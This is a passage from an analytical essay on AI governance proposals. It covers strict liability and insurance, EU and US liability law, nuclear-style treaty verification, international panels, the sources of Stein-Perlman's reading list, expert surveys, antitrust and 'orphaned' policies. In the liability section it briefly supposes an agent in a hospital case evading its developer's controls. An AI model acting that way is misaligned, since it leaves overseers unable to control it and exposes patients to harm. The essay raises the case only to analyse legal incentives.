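The main argument for liability is that it makes developers careful without requiring the government to know which precautions work. If a $10 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would reduce expected harm by $20 million. A developer that never pays for accidents saves $10 million by skipping the test, but a strictly liable developer can expect to save money by running it. Negligence gives a weaker incentive because the victim's lawyers would have to find out that the test existed and convince a court that a careful developer would have used it.

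The argument fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If an accident would cost $10 trillion and the developer is worth $500 billion, cutting the chance by the same two percentage points is worth $200 billion to society but only $10 billion to the developer, which can't lose more than it has. The developer would skip a $50 billion precaution that everyone else would want it to take. If the accident killed everyone, no one would survive to bring a claim. This is a serious objection for a list written with existential risk in mind.

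One reply is compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to cover a developer's accidents would want to inspect its safety measures and charge more for poor ones. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

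The law professor Gabriel Weil replies more directly that courts should charge developers for near misses. If the agent in the hospital case had evaded its developer's controls, and the same failure could have led to a far worse disaster, a court could add punitive damages in proportion to that larger risk. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the risk before the disaster happened. But the court would have to estimate a very uncertain probability, and the method requires a smaller accident to happen first. Liability looks well suited to harms like the patient's but much less reliable for the largest ones, so audits or licensing must play a larger part in preventing those.

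### Liability law in Europe and the United States

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. This would have helped people harmed by an AI system, who can hardly know what happened inside it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it, and it did so later that year.

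The EU revised its product liability law to explicitly cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient in the EU could use them to claim for an injury, but they don't cover every kind of loss, and the claimant generally still has to prove that the product was defective. The EU's approach is now closer to Villasenor's than to FLI's.

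In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems to fit the hospital case well, since neither the hospital nor the patient dealt with the developer. The Act would not address damages that exceed a developer's assets.

### What nuclear inspections suggest about an AI treaty

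A country with strict audits and liability still faces danger from models that other countries develop. Stein-Perlman's footnote on international agreements cites one source, Mauricio Baker's 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker addresses the problem that states may agree on the rules but still refuse to sign a treaty if they can't tell whether the others are complying.

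Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips would be no harder than the problems nuclear arms control solved. The first preparation is to develop a secure and affordable way for inspectors to check hardware without learning a country's secrets, which Shavit's chip monitoring is meant to provide. Nuclear inspectors had a simpler version of this problem. Under New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

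The second preparation is to build an incomplete verification system early, with powers and precedents that states can extend quickly once they have the political will. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shows why this could work. Its inspectors in Iraq concentrated on sites the government had declared, and discovered the extent of a secret weapons program only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. The agency was able to make this change fairly quickly because it already had inspectors and a legal framework.

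Baker's optimism depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large numbers of specialized chips. More efficient training weakens that assumption, just as it weakens the case for compute thresholds, and gives states a reason to start preparing sooner.

### An agency or a panel

Stein-Perlman's list includes a proposal for an international panel and another for an international agency. A panel of experts reviews the evidence and reports to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. If one country suspected another of secretly training a dangerous model, a panel could explain how dangerous such a model might be. An agency with inspection powers could ask to see the data center if the suspected country had agreed to inspections.

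The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Summit Recommendations* (2023), written before the British summit, called for a working group to design a global body that would coordinate governance, advise on safety standards and "ensure global adherence". Governments have accepted panels more readily. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can report on risks but can't carry out inspections.

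The usual objection to an agency is that the United States and China won't agree on common rules. Hadfield and Clark also think such agreement is unlikely, but their proposal doesn't require it. Private regulators could work across borders, and each country would license only those whose results met its own goals. In their example, a company selling facial recognition can use a single private regulator to enter several countries that set different targets for how the system treats demographic groups. This could work well for products, because a country can keep an unapproved product out of its market, but it offers little protection against a dangerous model that a foreign developer never tries to sell there.

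The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, is a much weaker agreement. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, six countries and ten companies signed it, among them France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

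Without a common limit, even an agency with full access to every data center would have no violations to detect. The alerts are more promising. If the signatories get used to reporting serious incidents to one another, that will set a small precedent of the kind Baker recommends, though it still won't include the two countries that matter most for a treaty.

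## Whose proposals the list gathers and how readers responded

Muehlhauser, the Future of Life Institute, and Anderljung and colleagues all approach AI policy out of concern about existential risk, and much of the list comes from the same circle. The final EA Forum version of *AI policy ideas* has 88 entries, not counting the footnotes and the line for private lists. Two works appear twice, so the list contains 86 different sources.

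### A count by origin

In the table, newspaper and magazine articles count as press, whoever wrote them. Every other source is classified by the organization that issued it or, if there was none, by the first author's workplace at the time. The existential-risk group includes posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, as well as work from university centers with that focus, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

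| Origin | Whole post | Under "Lists" |
|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk and effective altruist organizations | 40 | 11 |
| Governments, politicians and intergovernmental bodies | 14 | 3 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 9 | 0 |
| Other academics and think tanks | 8 | 1 |
| Standards bodies, industry groups and others | 6 | 0 |
| National security institutes | 4 | 2 |
| AI companies | 3 | 1 |
| Critics of present harms | 2 | 0 |

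Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, Shavit counts as an academic because he was at Harvard, though his paper is about preventing catastrophes. Moving half a dozen such cases would still leave the existential-risk group with close to half the sources and no other group with more than about a fifth.

Four of the five lists at the top of the post, the ones Stein-Perlman most wants people to read, come from the same group. The fifth is the 2020 report whose lead author, Brundage, worked at OpenAI. The first government source is the ninth entry, for Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader.

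The list has only two entries from critics of AI's present harms. One is a brief on the EU's AI Act from the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. The other is a set of guidelines from The Public Voice, a civil society coalition. Academic lawyers are slightly better represented, with Hadfield, Villasenor and Olivia Erdélyi among the eight academics and think tanks. But much of the legal work comes from the existential-risk group, through the Legal Priorities Project, which later became the Institute for Law & AI.

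The table understates the companies' part because its company row omits three sources that Anthropic staff helped produce. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote two of the "Ideas" entries, one with Hadfield and one with Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge. Clark and a colleague, Jared Mueller, also helped prepare evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, submitted to the government's review of computing capacity.

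It also hides the variety of the press articles. The writers include Paul Scharre, from a national security think tank, Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on algorithmic bias, and Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Another article, in *Compact*, is titled "We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I."

The sources Stein-Perlman struck through are harder to identify because text-only copies of the post lose the lines. However, these copies run some entries together, and LessWrong's copy does the same to the word "Strikethrough" where he explains the convention. If those are the struck entries, he struck 27, including all eleven replies to government requests for comment, nine of the 14 government sources and three of the four from national security institutes. Only ten of the 40 sources from the existential-risk group would be struck, and nine of those are replies to requests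 for comment. Nothing under "Ideas" or in the press section appears to be struck.

Stein-Perlman states his perspective in the post's second sentence, so this skew is not surprising. He also thanks Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Cambridge center, and Jakub Kraus for sources, and took others from GCR Policy's database and a private list. The skew matters mainly to readers who see licensing or audits in entry after entry and take the repetition as independent support for them. Many of the authors worked together, and Markus Anderljung alone led two of the entries and co-wrote several more.

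### What this community agreed on

Two surveys measure agreement more directly than the number of entries does. Stein-Perlman ranked one of them third under "Lists". For Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), Max Räuker and Michael Aird wrote to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the far future. They received 107 responses (47 percent) in October and November 2022. Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, commissioned the project.

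Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals". An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The survey's example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. Respondents also gave their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of very powerful AI with good long-term results. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

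Räuker and Aird announced the survey on the EA Forum (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023), but the post doesn't include the survey's results for the 53 goals. Readers at first had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because it had reached the limit on individual users, but the sharing policy remained. The post drew considerable interest, with 157 points on the forum, but outsiders can't cite the survey as they would a published consensus.

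The survey also aged quickly. A member of the team commented that it predated ChatGPT, which had "majorly changed the landscape", and that later readers might notice odd omissions. The commenter still recommended it as a second-level introduction and mentioned that two training programs had put it on their reading lists. Rethink Priorities considered a follow-up.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung worked, published the full results of its own survey. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts surveyed responded, from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The experts rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, and on average they agreed with all 50. About 98 percent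 agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and have testers attack their systems. In *New Survey*, a summary of the results, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues add that a majority supported every practice but one.

Such broad agreement on outside audits is impressive because some respondents worked at companies that would have to undergo them. But since every item won broad support, the survey doesn't show which practices the experts would drop if a company could adopt only ten. The questions were also about what companies should do, not what the law should require, and an expert could favor voluntary audits while opposing a mandate. Räuker and Aird came closer to asking for priorities with their question about funding, although respondents could still welcome money for every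 goal.

### Competition law as an example of a gap

Stein-Perlman gathers three sources on antitrust, the law that protects competition. They are mostly about whether it would stop AI companies from cooperating on safety. If two competitors agreed to delay a risky model, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, which is why Muehlhauser wanted an exemption. There is much less about whether regulators should use the same law against the companies' size, although Khan raises that question in an article in *The New York Times*.

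Hauke Hillebrandt, an EA Forum author, addressed that neglected side in *M&A in AI* (2023). Hillebrandt argues that large technology companies have bought so many AI startups since 2010 that investing in new ones has become unattractive, and that regulators should therefore make the buyer prove that a merger won't harm the market. *AI Competition* (2023), the series that includes *M&A in AI*, adds that access to compute, talent and data also favors the biggest companies.

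In 2024 Hillebrandt asked regulators to review Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which had escaped scrutiny because DeepMind had little revenue, and DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. Hillebrandt also asked them to consider breaking up the combined Google DeepMind.

One commenter objected that a separate DeepMind would soon compete with Google's remaining researchers, making a coordinated slowdown harder. Another thought DeepMind and OpenAI could coordinate more easily than their giant backers could. Hillebrandt was unsure whether a breakup would raise or lower the risk, and replied that the post had only called for a closer look.

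The objection is strong for anyone mainly concerned about existential risk, because a policy that benefits consumers may speed up a race. It may also explain why merger control had so little appeal in these circles. *M&A in AI* had 9 points on the EA Forum and 2 on LessWrong.

### Comments and later links

By April 2025, *AI policy ideas* had seven comments and a modest score of 24 points on LessWrong, but it appeared first on the site's *AI Governance* index page, directly above a post with 679 points. LessWrong normally orders such pages by how relevant users judge each post to be to the topic, so readers apparently found the list a useful introduction to the subject, even if few were excited by it.

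Most of the comments are about sources. One LessWrong commenter suggested five, including Cohen and Osborne's paper on legislation and Anthropic's proposal to invest in NIST. Stein-Perlman already had one of them, and the final version includes all five. On the EA Forum, Maas asked for a corrected link to the literature review, and Stein-Perlman updated it.

Another reader recommended the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's evidence on computing capacity, which was already on the list. The reader had seen GovAI's reply to the same review but "not the original one just below it". The slip shows how easily someone who knows what to look for can miss an entry in a long list of bare titles.

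One comment reproduces five priorities from Ezra Klein's *New York Times* column, which the post links to. Klein wants AI companies to spend more on studying whether people can understand what happens inside their models, and to protect their work from theft. He also wants better testing and audits, and liability for at least some of the harm their models cause. The fifth is what he calls "humanness". Companies choose whether a chatbot gives dull answers or has a sparkling personality that draws people into emotional attachment, and Klein asks whether society wants the second kind. No other entry in the post is devoted to that question.

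Nobody in either thread challenges the selection, order or merits of the proposals, and no substantial critique of the post seems to have appeared since. The people most likely to object, such as those focused on AI's present harms or opposed to regulation, probably had little reason to read it.

LessWrong recorded six links to the post from other posts in the three months after publication. Five came from Stein-Perlman's own writing or from AI Impacts' newsletter, which appeared on both forums. The sixth came from a summary of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. A group that later compiled a reading list on AI governance in China also credited Stein-Perlman's reading lists as an inspiration. The group organized its sources by theme and commented on some of them, both of which would have made *AI policy ideas* easier to use.

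The only real disagreement about format was over the companion list for AI companies. Geoffrey Miller wanted a shorter list of three or four readings of at most 2,000 words each, or about 40 minutes in all. Stein-Perlman answered that he had a different audience in mind and wasn't trying to make people "more likely" to read the list, since reading it was a good use of time for some people and not for others. That is a fair defense of a research tool, but a legislator's assistant with only 40 minutes would need somebody else to choose the readings.

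### "Orphaned" policies

In 2025 an author from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, complained more broadly on the EA Forum that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. The author said this left many good ideas "orphaned", with nobody to put them before people who could enact them. The author also argued that the movement was already "saturated with general policy ideas" and that thinking up more would rarely help. The complaint doesn't mention Stein-Perlman, but it is directly relevant to a list of such ideas.

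The author, an advocate looking for unfinished work two years after Stein-Perlman stopped updating the reading list, described eleven orphans. Seven match subjects with their own entries in Stein-Perlman's post: liability, antitrust, immigration, compute monitoring, autonomous weapons, standards, and controlled access to models for researchers. An eighth, a promise by AI companies to share enormous profits, is in the companion list.

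Most of the proposals lacked detail. On this view, it isn't enough to write that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register the chips' locations. A usable proposal would, for example, make the Department of Energy responsible and give it three full-time staff to collect and analyze yearly reports on the locations of all H100 and A100 chips. Shavit's paper does well on how often inspectors would need to visit, but doesn't specify who would employ them, what the penalties would be or who would pay for changes to the hardware.

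Anyone drafting a law has to answer such questions. When CAIP wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office. NIST seemed a natural choice until CAIP learned that it was not a regulator and did not want to enforce safety rules. A literature review would have been unlikely to reveal that reluctance. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and the major bills of late 2026 would also put their regulator in that department.

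A commenter replied that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because some promising ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful. The commenter went quickly through the eleven, was confident that only four were good, and thought one of those was not urgent. Visa reform, for instance, might bring in talented researchers but also spies. The author accepted that a field might have five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to putting five or ten times as much effort into the ideas.

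The author has the stronger argument about effort, since an idea takes an afternoon and a workable bill can take months. But somebody still has to decide which ideas are worth developing, and the commenter's doubts about most of the eleven suggest that this sorting was far from finished.
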